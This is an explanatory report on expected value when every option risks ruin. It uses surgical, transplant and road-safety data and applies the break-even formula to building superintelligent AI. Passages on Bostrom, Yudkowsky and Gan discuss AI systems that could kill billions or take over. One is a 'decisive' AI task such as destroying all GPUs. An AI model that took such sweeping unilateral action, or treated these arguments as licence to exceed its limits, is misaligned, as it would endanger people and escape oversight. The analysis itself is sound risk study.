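# When a high chance of catastrophe can still justify going ahead: expected value when every option is dangerous

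## Why a high risk of ruin does not settle a decision

Ruin, or catastrophe, is an outcome that is very bad and beyond recovery, such as death, bankruptcy or human extinction. People normally treat a large chance of ruin as reason enough to refuse an option, which is sensible because refusing normally leaves them safe. But sometimes refusing is at least as likely to end in ruin as going ahead, and then people cannot decide by looking only at the risk of going ahead.

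Suppose someone offers a healthy person a large sum of money to play Russian roulette once, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. Now suppose a surgeon offers a patient an operation that kills one patient in six, for a disease that will otherwise kill her within days. Accepting carries the same one-in-six risk of death in both cases, yet almost everyone would advise the healthy person to refuse and the patient to accept. *Teenagers and Risk Assessment* (Schneier, 2007) relays the psychologist Valerie Reyna's observation that most adults immediately reject the idea of playing Russian roulette, even for a prize of $1 million.

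The difference lies in what happens to someone who declines. A healthy person who refuses the roulette has decades of life ahead, while a patient who refuses the operation has a few days. The prize does not explain the difference, because if anything the roulette has the better good outcome, since its survivor is richer as well as alive.

The surgical case closely resembles a real one. In acute type A aortic dissection, the inner wall of the body's main artery tears and the damage involves the section nearest the heart. David (2025), in *Surgery for acute type A aortic dissection*, cites a German registry of 2,137 consecutive patients in which 16.9% died within 30 days of surgery, almost exactly the risk of death in Russian roulette. Kilic (2026), in *Organ Malperfusion and Mortality in Acute Type 1 Aortic Dissection*, reports that without treatment 1–2% of patients die every hour and 30–68%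 die within two days. American guidelines therefore give urgent surgery their strongest recommendation, as *Aortic dissection as a disease of vascular wall homeostasis* notes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens developing superhuman AI to surgery of this kind rather than to Russian roulette.

### The terms of the comparison

The alternative is what would happen if the chooser did not take the risky action, including any dangers that would bring. The risk of the alternative is close to zero for the healthy person, but for the dissection patient it is a 30–68% chance of dying within two days.

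The conditional probability of ruin is the probability of ruin given that the chooser takes a particular option. Comparing options requires this probability for each one. Evangelista, Maldonado and colleagues (2016), in *Insights from the International Registry of Acute Aortic Dissection*, report that in recent years about 22% of patients with type A aortic dissection died in hospital. That figure averages over the roughly 90% of patients who had surgery, of whom 18% died, and the 10% who had only medical treatment, of whom 57% died. A patient deciding whether to have the operation needs the two separate rates.

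Ruin differs in kind from a large loss. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defines a ruin problem as one with some chance of unrecoverable loss, and gives the examples of a gambler who loses his entire fortune and a species that goes extinct. A gambler with £100 who loses £99 can still try to win it back. If he loses the last pound too, he loses the chance to make any later bets.

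The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2013) describes a bet that a revolver with one bullet will not fire. The bettor wins a dollar if it doesn't fire and loses a dollar if it does. This is a good bet, because its expected value is five sixths of a dollar minus one sixth, or about 67 cents. If the bettor would lose their life instead of a dollar, the bet is terrible, even though the odds are the same.

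Expected utility is the same kind of average, but it replaces dollars, or years of life, with a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person choosing. To find the expected utility of an act A, we multiply the probability of each possible outcome o, given A, by the utility of o, and add up the results: EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates the reason for this change of scale with Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000 or nothing. The expected payout is 10,000 ducats, more than the price, yet buying the ticket is sensible only for the rich man in the example, not for the pauper. Suppose that utility is the square root of wealth, that the rich man has a million ducats, and that the pauper has only 9,000. Buying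 the ticket raises the rich man's expected utility slightly, from 1,000 to about 1,000.5, but cuts the pauper's from about 95 to about 71, because it gives him an even chance of ending up with nothing.

This calculation depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are, as well as their order. The same encyclopedia entry imagines a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. She would most like to stay dry without an umbrella, then to stay dry with one, and least like to get wet. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, her order of preference is the same, but taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. So knowing only that death is the worst outcome on the list is not enough to make a choice.

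Writers on risky choices often say "expected value" for both kinds of average. This does little harm as long as "value" means how much an outcome matters, not just how many ducats or years it brings.

Suppose the healthy person in the opening cases can expect to live 40 more years. Playing roulette, with its one-in-six risk of death, reduces that to about 33, so the money would have to make up for nearly seven years of life. Now suppose the patient can expect 20 years after a successful operation and a week without one. Surgery carries the same one-in-six risk, but it raises her life expectancy from a week to about 16.7 years.

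### What "riskier" can mean

Arguments about dangerous choices often stall on the word "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk lists several uses: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its statistical expectation (probability multiplied by severity). "Riskier" is ambiguous as a result, and people use it to make at least three different claims about an option.

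A high risk can still be lower than the risk of the alternative. Surgery for type A dissection has an 18% death rate, compared with 57% without surgery. The gap between those figures is not exactly what any one patient gains from surgery, since nobody assigned the treatments at random. David notes, for example, that patients in their eighties have the operation less often than patients in their seventies. But the hourly death rate of the untreated disease is so high that surgery is almost certainly safer.

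The comparison reverses in type B dissection, a related condition that spares the section of the aorta nearest the heart. Evangelista and colleagues report that 30% of type B patients died after open surgery and 10% died on medical treatment alone. Selection affects these numbers too, because doctors use surgery for patients who arrive with complications. Even so, knowing that major surgery on the aorta is very dangerous is not enough to decide which patients should have it.

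Adults with an advanced form of β-thalassaemia major, a severe inherited anaemia, can face a choice between a bone marrow transplant and transfusions. *Reassessing the approach to informed consent* (Pisu, Caocci and colleagues, 2014) reports that a transplant from an unrelated donor might cure the disease but kills about 30% of such patients. Transfusions, together with drugs that remove excess iron, offer a life expectancy of fifteen years or more. The transplant is more dangerous in the near term, so the case for it rests on how much better life would be without the disease. Pisu and colleagues asked 25 transplant patients what risk of death they considered acceptable, and the average answer was 29.6%. Nine of the original 34 patients had died and could not be asked, so the average among people facing the choice may well be lower.

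Health researchers use the standard gamble to measure how much risk people will accept for a chance at a better outcome. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* applies this method to breast reconstruction. An interviewer offers a choice between a certain, middling outcome and a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, then lowers the chance of the best outcome until the person prefers the certain one. Someone who is indifferent when that chance reaches 90% gives the middling outcome a utility of 0.9, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

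**An option with a more visible or immediate risk can have a lower total risk.** *Comparison of surgical and radiotherapy outcomes in octogenarians* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares survival after surgery and radiotherapy among Americans aged 80 and over with early-stage lung cancer. Survival was lower with surgery for the first seven months, because some patients died during or soon after the operation, but higher after that. Median survival was 67 months with surgery and 33 with radiotherapy. Among patients diagnosed in 2018, about 23% of the surgical group died within three years, compared with 50% of the radiotherapy group.

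Frailer patients tend to get radiotherapy, which surely explains part of that gap, and the database lacked detailed information on patients' other illnesses. Hua and colleagues tried to account for this by looking at patients who had radiotherapy after refusing the surgery their doctors recommended. These patients still died at a rate about 57% higher than similar patients who had the surgery.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, compared fatal road crashes over the next twelve months with those in earlier years and estimated that about 1,600 more people died on the roads. That is about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked flights. Other causes may have contributed to the increase. But Gigerenzer also cites a calculation that driving 12 miles carries about the same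 risk of death as a nonstop flight, which makes it plausible that switching to driving increased deaths. Flying may have seemed more dangerous because a plane crash kills many people at once and is widely reported, whereas road deaths come one or a few at a time.

### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, the case for taking a dangerous path is short:

1. Every available option carries a substantial risk of ruin.
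2. The right way to rank the options is by expected value.
3. Going ahead has a higher expected value than the alternative.
4. Therefore, going ahead is justified.

Premise 1 can be doubted on factual grounds, and the most likely mistake is leaving out an option. A dangerous option may be better than one alternative but worse than another that nobody considered. Someone who weighed only open surgery against drugs for type B dissection would miss a treatment that surgeons deliver from inside the blood vessel. Evangelista and colleagues report that 10.6% of patients died in hospital after this treatment, against 33.9% after open surgery. In other choices, the overlooked option may be delay, a smaller first step, or a partial commitment.

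The doubt about premise 2 is philosophical, since no measurement could show that expected value is the right standard. Taleb and colleagues reject that standard for ruin on a global scale. They hold that the harm would be effectively infinite, so no finite benefit can balance even a small chance of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) groups the objections to the standard theory into four kinds: some outcomes may have infinite or unbounded value, some goods may not be comparable on a single scale, the evidence may be too thin to support precise probabilities, and a reasonable person may dislike risk more than the theory permits.

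Premise 3 is open to both empirical and moral doubt. The conditional probabilities may be wrong, or may come from people unlike the one who has to choose. The calculation also requires value judgements about how bad ruin would be and how good success would be. In *A small chance of disaster*, Broome (2013) makes this point about climate change, arguing that judging the importance of a small chance of disaster takes a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be. Broome also points out that the option with the highest expected utility may not be the one most likely to turn out best. Premise 3 can therefore be true of a gamble that will probably fail, or false of one that will probably succeed.

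Calling a risk "justified" also raises the moral question of who may accept it. In the thalassaemia study, physicians put the acceptable risk of death at 19.6% on average, ten points below their patients' answer to the same question. The transplant's 30% risk was well over the physicians' limit but almost exactly at the patients'. It seems natural to let the patient decide, since her life is at stake. A government or company that accepts a risk of ruin on behalf of millions of other people cannot give that reason, however well it has ranked the options.

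## The break-even risk, and how to compare two large risks

Going ahead beats declining only while its risk of ruin stays under some limit, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find that limit. Call going ahead A and the alternative B, and suppose that each ends either in ruin or in success. Write pA and pB for the two conditional probabilities of ruin, and VA and VB for the value of success under each option, or its prize. To keep things simple, let ruin have a value of zero for now. Then:

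EV(A) = (1 − pA) × VA

EV(B) = (1 − pB) × VB

A is better when the top line is larger than the bottom one. Dividing both by VA and rearranging gives:

pA < 1 − (1 − pB) × VB/VA

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of ruin at which A and B have equal expected value.

Suppose A carries a 60% risk of ruin, B carries an 80% risk, and the prizes are equal. VB/VA is then 1, so the break-even risk equals B's risk, 80%, and A's risk is well below it. Someone who refuses A because they find a 60% chance of ruin intolerable ends up with B, which cuts their chance of survival from 40% to 20%.

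A can also be the better option even if it is more dangerous. Suppose A's risk is 70% and B's is 40%, but A's prize is three times as large. If B's prize is 1, B's expected value is 0.6 and A's is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9. A's break-even risk is 1 − 0.6/3, or 80%, so A is the better bet at any risk below that.

If B's risk rises to 90% and the prizes stay the same, the break-even risk rises to 1 − 0.1/3, or about 97%. Small errors in estimating A's risk can then change which option is better. B is worth 0.10, while A is worth 0.15 at a 95% risk and only 0.06 at 98%. Few people could claim to tell a 95% risk from a 98% one in a situation nobody has faced before, so a very high break-even risk justifies choosing A less than it seems to.

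The limit can also fall below zero, which means A is the worse option even if it is perfectly safe. For example, if A's prize were half of B's and B's risk were 40%, the formula would give −20%.

Bostrom calculates a break-even risk for superintelligence. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left if nobody ever launches it. After a successful launch they would have about 1,400, because he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

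The resemblance to the 97% above is a coincidence. Bostrom gives the alternative no separate probability of ruin, because the 40-year figure already accounts for ordinary death. In the terms used here, pB is zero, so the break-even risk depends only on the ratio of the prizes. Adding a separate risk of dying of old age would count the same deaths twice.

In Bostrom's general version, the limit is 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0), where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the corresponding weights for quality of life. This is the same formula as before, because someone with a constant yearly death rate m can expect to live 1/m more years. If success brought only 60 years instead of 1,400, at the same quality, the limit would drop from 97% to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, it would be 67%. All these limits assume that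 the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the first. Jones (2024), whose economic model Bostrom summarises, found that the answer depends heavily on how fast the value of extra gains declines.

### When ruin is not zero

The chooser can set ruin at zero if both options lead to the same ruin and both prizes are measured from it. But people often measure prizes from some other point. Take the 70% and 40% risks again, with prizes of 3 and 1, but suppose the prizes are measured from a neutral point and ruin lies 2 units below it. A is then worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, and B is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. B is now the better option, although the probabilities haven't changed.

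The original formula still works here if the prizes are measured relative to ruin. They are then 5 and 3, so the break-even risk is 1 − 0.6 × 3/5, or 64%. A's risk of 70% is above that. A claim that success would be "three times as good" can therefore be used in the formula only if it compares gains over ruin.

Sometimes the two options lead to different kinds of ruin. A gamble might drag down bystanders when it fails, for example, while declining would ruin only the chooser. Let RA be the value of ruin under A. The expected value of A is VA − pA × (VA − RA), so A is better when:

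pA < (VA − EV(B)) / (VA − RA)

In the earlier choice between A, with a 60% risk of ruin, and B, with an 80% risk, both prizes were worth 1 and ruin was worth 0. If ruin under A is instead worth −1, the limit on A's risk falls from 80% to 0.8/2, or 40%. A's 60% risk exceeds that limit, so A becomes the wrong choice even though it is less likely to end in ruin. If ruin is worth −1 under B and 0 under A, B's expected value is −0.6 and the limit on A's risk is 160%. A limit above 100% means that A would be preferable even if it were certain to fail.

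### Why a shared danger cancels

People who expect disaster anyway often feel they have little to lose by adding another danger. Whether they are right depends on how the new option changes the old danger.

Suppose the chooser faces a shared risk s whichever option is taken, and options A and B add further risks a and b. The chooser must escape both dangers to collect the prize, worth VA or VB, so the comparison is between (1 − s) × (1 − a) × VA and (1 − s) × (1 − b) × VB. The factor (1 − s) cancels. A is therefore at least as good as B as long as a is no more than 1 − (1 − b) × VB/VA, the same limit as without the shared risk.

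If A removes the background danger, the factor (1 − s) applies only to B, and the limit on A's own risk becomes 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − b) × VB/VA. Suppose the prizes are equal, B adds no risk of its own, and the background danger is 50%. If that danger remains under both options, no added risk is worth taking. If A removes it, A's own risk can be as high as 50%. If A halves it to 25%, the limit is 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one third.

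When B's risk rises from 40% to 90%, the comparison with A depends on whether A shares the new danger. B's chance of survival falls from 60% to 10%, so the chance of surviving the new danger must be one in six. If A shares that danger, its chance of survival also falls to a sixth of what it was, from 30% to 5%. A's total risk is then 95%, still under the 97% limit, but A is only one and a half times as good as B, as it was before. If the new danger threatens only people who choose B, A keeps its 30% chance of survival and becomes nine times as good as B.

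*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary trial that shows why large risks are easy to compare wrongly. Researchers force some people to play Russian roulette once, and after 28 days compare their death rate with that of people who didn't play. In a population where nobody would otherwise have died, roulette adds about 16.7 percentage points to the death rate. In one where 90% would have died anyway, it raises the rate only to 91.7%. Measured by the difference, roulette looks nearly harmless to the very ill. But in both populations it kills one in six of those who would otherwise have lived, so the survival ratio, the chance of surviving with roulette divided by the chance without it, is five sixths in each.

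The rule fails when the prize pays out even after ruin. A man who is 90% likely to die this month may be able to leave the roulette money to his children. Playing lowers his chance of survival by less than two percentage points, and the money arrives whether or not he survives. The background danger makes the gamble more attractive for him, because death under A is no longer worth zero.

The cancelling also assumes that A is as dangerous for people who would escape the shared danger as for everyone else. Strictly, the relevant risk for A is the risk to people who would otherwise survive. If a drug killed only patients with weak hearts, and the disease would have killed all of them anyway, the drug would not reduce the number of survivors.

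The physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps gave the general principle in 1958. As Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps*, a harmful thing such as smoking can only make a difference to people who would otherwise have lived, so we should measure its effect against the number of those people. Likewise, we should measure the effect of a helpful thing such as the polio vaccine against the number of people who would otherwise have fallen ill. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) gives conditions under which these ratios carry over from one setting to another. Huitfeldt illustrates the idea with a gene that makes its carriers allergic to a drug. If carriers are equally common in two groups, and are no sicker than other people to begin with, the drug will have the same survival ratio in both.

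Blood pressure treatment prevents more strokes among people who face a higher risk of stroke. In trial data reanalysed by Colnet and colleagues, treatment cut the five-year risk by about 40% for people at both moderate and mild risk. This lowered the risk by 8 percentage points in the moderate-risk group but only 0.6 points in the mild-risk group. If the drug also carried a 1% chance of something as bad as a stroke, it would still be worth taking for people at moderate risk, but not for those at mild risk.

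Many dangerous options help some people and harm others. Suppose an operation saves half of those who would otherwise die and kills one in six of those who would otherwise live. If the background risk of death is 10%, the operation doubles the risk to 20%. If the background risk is 60%, the operation cuts it to about 37%. The two effects balance when the background risk is 25%. In practice the two rates are hard to find because, as Colnet and colleagues point out, trial data cannot separate the two effects when both are present.

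### Difference, ratio and log odds

When someone compares two options for dealing with the same danger, how they measure improvement doesn't affect which option ranks higher. A 40% chance of survival is better than a 20% chance on any sensible scale. The measure starts to matter when the improvements have different starting points, such as when someone must choose between cutting one risk from 10% to zero and cutting another from 99% to 98%.

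There are three common scales for comparing two risks. The difference is the number of percentage points by which the risk falls. The survival ratio is the new chance of survival divided by the old one. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds of survival, which are the chance of survival divided by the chance of ruin. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Cut in risk | Difference | Survival ratio | Gain in log odds |
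|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 0% | 10 points | 1.11 | infinite |
| 10% to 1% | 9 points | 1.10 | 3.5 bits |
| 99% to 98% | 1 point | 2.00 | 1.0 bit |

Measured by the difference in the chance of survival, removing the 10% risk is ten times as good as the one-point cut. The one-point cut is better when measured by the ratio, because it doubles the chance of survival from 1% to 2%. On the log-odds scale, completely removing a risk, however small, is better than any finite improvement.

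The right scale depends on what other risks the chooser must survive to get the benefit. Suppose two towns of 1,000 people each face one danger, and a government can help only one of them. Removing one town's 10% risk saves 100 people on average, and cutting the other's risk by one percentage point saves 10. The difference in risk gives the right answer here, because each town's survivors face no further danger.

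Suppose instead that one group has to get through both dangers in turn. Its chance of surviving is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Removing the 10% risk raises this to 1%, while cutting the 99% risk to 98% raises it to 1.8%. The one-point cut now adds nine times as much to the group's chance of survival as the ten-point cut. This is because the chances of surviving successive dangers multiply, and removing the 10% risk increases the first chance by only about 11%, while the one-point cut doubles the second.

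Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out how to divide a budget among several dangers of this kind. In their example, raising the chance of surviving one catastrophe from 4% to 9% does more good than raising the chance of surviving another from 40% to 80%, because the first improvement gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both and the second gives 3.2%. Their rule is to divide each danger's chance of survival by how much that chance rises per dollar, and to spend first on the danger with the lowest result. Spending on that danger raises its result until it equals the next lowest, and from then on the budget is split between the two. They gave the problem to 2,072 people, who spent too little on the dangers they were least likely to survive.

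The effect is weaker when all the risks are small. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga compared a danger with a 90% chance of survival and one with a 99% chance. A small improvement to the first raises the overall chance of survival by only about 10% more than an equal improvement to the second. For risks below about 10%, counting percentage points is nearly good enough. The ratio is essential when some of the risks are very large, as they are in the situations this report covers.

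Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI is close to zero. He has proposed, partly as a joke, that people should measure their efforts in log odds of human survival. Doubling a minute chance of survival barely changes the percentage, so the effort may seem pointless, but it adds about one bit on the log-odds scale. Near zero, comparing log odds is almost the same as comparing survival chances by their ratio, because doubling the chance roughly doubles the odds.

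But the average of log odds can give the wrong answer for a single bet. Compare a certain 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The coin toss gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so anyone who wants to survive should take it. But its average log odds are those of a 0.32% chance, so someone maximising that average would turn it down. They would also have a reason to avoid useful information, which makes the average hard to defend as a measure of success. The gamble scores as a 0.55% chance before they see how the coin landed, but on average only as a 0.32% chance afterwards.

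The scale makes more sense as a working rule for a long effort. A gambler who expects to make many more bets should stake only a fraction of their money each time, and refuse a 51% chance of doubling everything if the other 49% is bankruptcy. Similarly, people who expect many chances to multiply a small probability can reasonably measure progress by counting doublings, though their final aim is still the probability itself.

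Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, looks for a scale on which equal steps down in extinction risk would justify equal spending, and doubts that log odds provide one. Statisticians favour log odds largely for mathematical convenience. Howes wonders whether it would be better to keep probabilities and outcomes separate, and his own example is a good reason to do so. For a single danger with a fixed payoff, halving a 50% risk is far better than halving a 1% risk, because it lowers the risk by 25 percentage points rather than half a point. But if those are yearly risks that persist, halving the 50% risk raises the expected time to extinction from two years to four, while halving the 1% risk raises it from 100 years to 200.

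### What a cut in risk is worth when later risks remain

That reversal is the starting point for a well-known argument about existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its potential. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the total expected value of all future centuries is v × (1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth 4v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

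Now suppose someone can reduce the risk in this century only. If humanity survives the century, it gets v for the century itself and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v × (1 − r)/r. Surviving is therefore worth v/r in total. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving by f × r, so the gain is f × r × v/r = f × v.

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The cut is ten times larger in the 20% case, but the future it protects is expected to be only a tenth as long. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century of value, because the risk returns in the next century.

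Cutting the risk by d percentage points is worth d × v/r, so the same cut is worth less when r is higher. A one-point cut is worth half a century when the risk is 2% and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. On these assumptions, higher risks weaken the argument that protecting humanity is overwhelmingly important because the risks are so high.

Later dangers matter so much in Thorstad's argument because he compares a cut in extinction risk with other good causes, such as relieving poverty, whose benefits those dangers do not shrink in the same way. But they cancel when the choice is between two ways of facing this century, because they shrink both prizes equally. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists ignoring background risk among the errors that lead people to overestimate the value of cutting extinction risk.

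The result depends on the assumptions, and Thorstad tries several changes to them. If each century is better than the last, so that the Nth is worth N times as much as this one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20% and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. Growth raises the value of safety, but by much less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century, starting from 20%, is worth only five ninths of a century.

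Assuming that the danger will end makes the most difference. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% after that. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries, or about 160 if the later risk is 0.01%. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead of two, the value falls back to about a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon, because greater wisdom, greater wealth and settlements in space all seem to him too slow or too weak to cut the risk that far.

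He leaves out advanced AI, except in a footnote where he says the question is too large for the paper. When Harris summarized the journal version, *High risk, low reward*, one reader complained that most people who expect the dangerous period to be short do so mainly because of AI. Another reader thought it was fair to address such a contested claim separately. The first reader seems right about how much is at stake, since an AI system that permanently ended the danger would do far more than cut one century's risk. But the complaint is not evidence that such a system is likely.

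*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, instead questions whether the constant risk is so high. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that a standard figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Someone who found 0.1% and 0.01% equally believable would expect the future to last 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 years at the higher risk and 10,000 at the lower. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to the lower estimate, would give the same expected length. So even a moderate chance that the risk is low can restore much of the future's expected value.

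### A limit from someone who expects disaster

Yudkowsky has also named a risk he would accept. In a 2022 essay on the website of MIRI, his institute, he writes that he would take an AI system that could carry out some enormous, decisive task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This sounds monstrous out of context, and it would be monstrous from someone who thought the world would otherwise be safe. If success would be equally good under either option, someone who puts the risk of the alternative at 5% should accept no more than 5%.

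Yudkowsky puts the risk of the alternative close to 100%. He argues that the hardware for advanced AI is everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can, so he thinks the most careful developers would only delay the disaster by holding back.

By the break-even formula, someone who thinks declining carries a 99% risk of ruin should accept a risk of up to 99% from going ahead, so Yudkowsky's limit of 50% is much stricter than his own beliefs require. He does not seem to mean that he would be indifferent between the two options at 50%. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting the risk below near-certainty, and that anyone who managed that could probably get it under 5% with a little more work. The bad outcome his limit covers is also often much less severe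 than the extinction he otherwise expects, since a billion deaths would leave most of humanity alive.

The requirement that the system do something decisive matters as much as the percentage. Yudkowsky rejects proposals to build only weak, safe AI, because weak AI would not stop anyone else from building the dangerous kind. His example of a decisive task is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he says he does not advocate this. The rule about shared danger applies here. Suppose other developers would cause extinction with a probability of 95%. Building a system that had its own 50% risk of causing extinction and did not stop them would cut humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 2.5%. If the system did stop them, the chance would rise to 50%.

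This argument depends on the risk of the alternative, which is also its most disputable number. Yudkowsky allows that a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software would remove the deadline. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since called for governments to impose a global ban on advanced AI. If such a ban held, declining would become much safer, and a fifty percent chance of a billion deaths would be far too great a risk to accept.

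## Which conditional probabilities count, and what others will do

Yudkowsky's limit depended on what other developers would do if the careful ones held back. Such forecasts are often the weakest part of the comparison. The chooser knows the project well, but estimating the risk of declining it may require predicting what people the chooser has never met plan to do.

An overall forecast of disaster can't fill the gap. Suppose a panel of experts puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 31%, and a laboratory wants to use that figure in deciding whether to build a powerful system. Like the overall death rate for aortic dissection, that figure averages over the options:

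P(ruin) = P(A) × pA + P(B) × pB

Say the experts think the laboratory is 90% likely to go ahead. Their 31% might come from a 30% risk if it goes ahead and a 41% risk if it declines, which would make going ahead safer. But a 32% risk if it goes ahead and a 22% risk if it declines would also average 31%, and would make declining safer.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, runs into this problem when modelling competition between AI companies. The model requires the probability of catastrophe given that companies develop AI at full speed. One group of forecasters had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, but their forecast did not assume full speed. Gan treats 25% as a cautious low figure because the forecast also covers slower paths, which should carry less risk.

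### Breaking the risk of declining into branches

Suppose going ahead carries a 30% risk of ruin, and success is worth the same whoever achieves it. If the chooser declines, there is an 80% chance that a rival goes ahead instead, at a 50% risk. If the rival holds back too, a 5% risk remains from other causes. The risk of declining is the average of the two branches:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%

Going ahead is safer by 11 percentage points, although it is six times as dangerous as a world in which nobody acts.

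If q is the probability that the rival acts, the risk of declining is 5% + q × 45%. That equals 30% when q is about 56%, and below that point the chooser should decline. Two well-informed people who agree on every technical question could easily put q at 50% and 80%, and so reach opposite conclusions.

The case for going ahead also requires the rival to be clearly more dangerous than the chooser, not just likely to act. With q at 80%, declining is safer if the rival's risk is below about 36%. If the rival's risk were 30%, the same as the chooser's, declining would be safer at any q below 100%, because there would be some chance that nobody acted.

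All these sums assume that going ahead stops the rival. Suppose instead that the chooser's success removes the other 5% danger, but the rival still has an 80% chance of acting, with a 50% risk of catastrophe if it does. The chance of surviving the chooser's attempt is 70% and the chance of then surviving the rival is 60%, so the chance of surviving both is 42%. The total risk is therefore 58%, compared with 41% for declining, because the chooser's attempt adds a second danger to the rival's.

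Going ahead might discourage the rival without stopping it for certain. In this example, going ahead is safer only if it cuts the rival's chance of acting from 80% to below about 31%. A success that only sets an example or wins some market share probably wouldn't reduce the chance that much, which explains why Yudkowsky insisted on a system that could do something decisive.

### Planning only for the hopeful branch

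Someone who finds most of the branches hopeless may decide to plan only for the rest. This is sound if the branches they ignore end in ruin whichever option they choose, because those branches cannot affect which option is best.

Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recommends this sort of attitude to people who expect AI to cause human extinction. "Play to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still rescue a losing player. Because trying to limit the damage nearly always loses, a player who is far behind should work out which draws would allow a win, however unlikely, and play as if one of them were coming.

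Yudkowsky had already warned against similar advice. He thinks people in desperate situations adopt what he calls comfortable improbabilities. When something unpleasant seems to be true, they reason that they are doomed if it is, and plan as though it were false. Then they do the same with the next unpleasant thing. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being right and they are independent, someone who makes three is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. Yudkowsky allows that expected utility might justify making one such assumption, but never more than one.

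His other objection is that the supposedly hopeless branches are seldom completely hopeless. Suppose a drastic scheme works only if some assumption is true, and the assumption has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, the scheme raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points. If it is false, the scheme cuts the chance of survival from 10% to 4%, perhaps by destroying trust between people who need to cooperate. Weighted by probability, the gain is 5 points and the loss is 5.4, so the scheme is slightly worse than doing nothing. Someone who planned only for the first branch would see the 50-point gain and overlook the loss.

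Ladish agrees that nobody should bet everything on one clever scheme, and says that playing to your outs may mean spending most of the time looking for them. He separates comfortable improbabilities from things that must work for humanity to survive. The arithmetic supports this distinction. If survival requires three independent things to go right, each with a 10% chance, the overall chance is 0.1%. Raising one of them to 20% doubles the overall chance to 0.2%, without assuming that the other two will go right.

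Several readers of the essay still disliked the slogan. A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. One reader worried that people would play to the outs they could think of while ruining others they hadn't noticed. Another pointed out that "things may not be as bad as I think" is itself an out, and that if it is a likely one, an ordinary sensible strategy is better than almost any desperate plan. Ladish replied that he didn't know of any outs, only of some things that outs might require. The worry about ruining other outs seems right for plans that nobody can undo, but much less serious for research, which rarely closes off other options.

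"We are doomed unless we go ahead" can also be a comfortable improbability, an unlikely assumption adopted because it makes the decision easy. It sets the chance of catastrophe if we decline at 100%, and by the break-even formula almost any gamble is then acceptable. Someone who adopts it for that reason has ignored the possibility that the rival holds back.

### Predicting ruin and causing it

In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that some people might instead inherit genes that both incline them to smoke and make them prone to the disease. He was wrong, but suppose he had been right, and that 15% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers got lung cancer for this reason alone. The probability of lung cancer given that someone smokes would then be 15%, even though the probability of smoking causing it would be zero.

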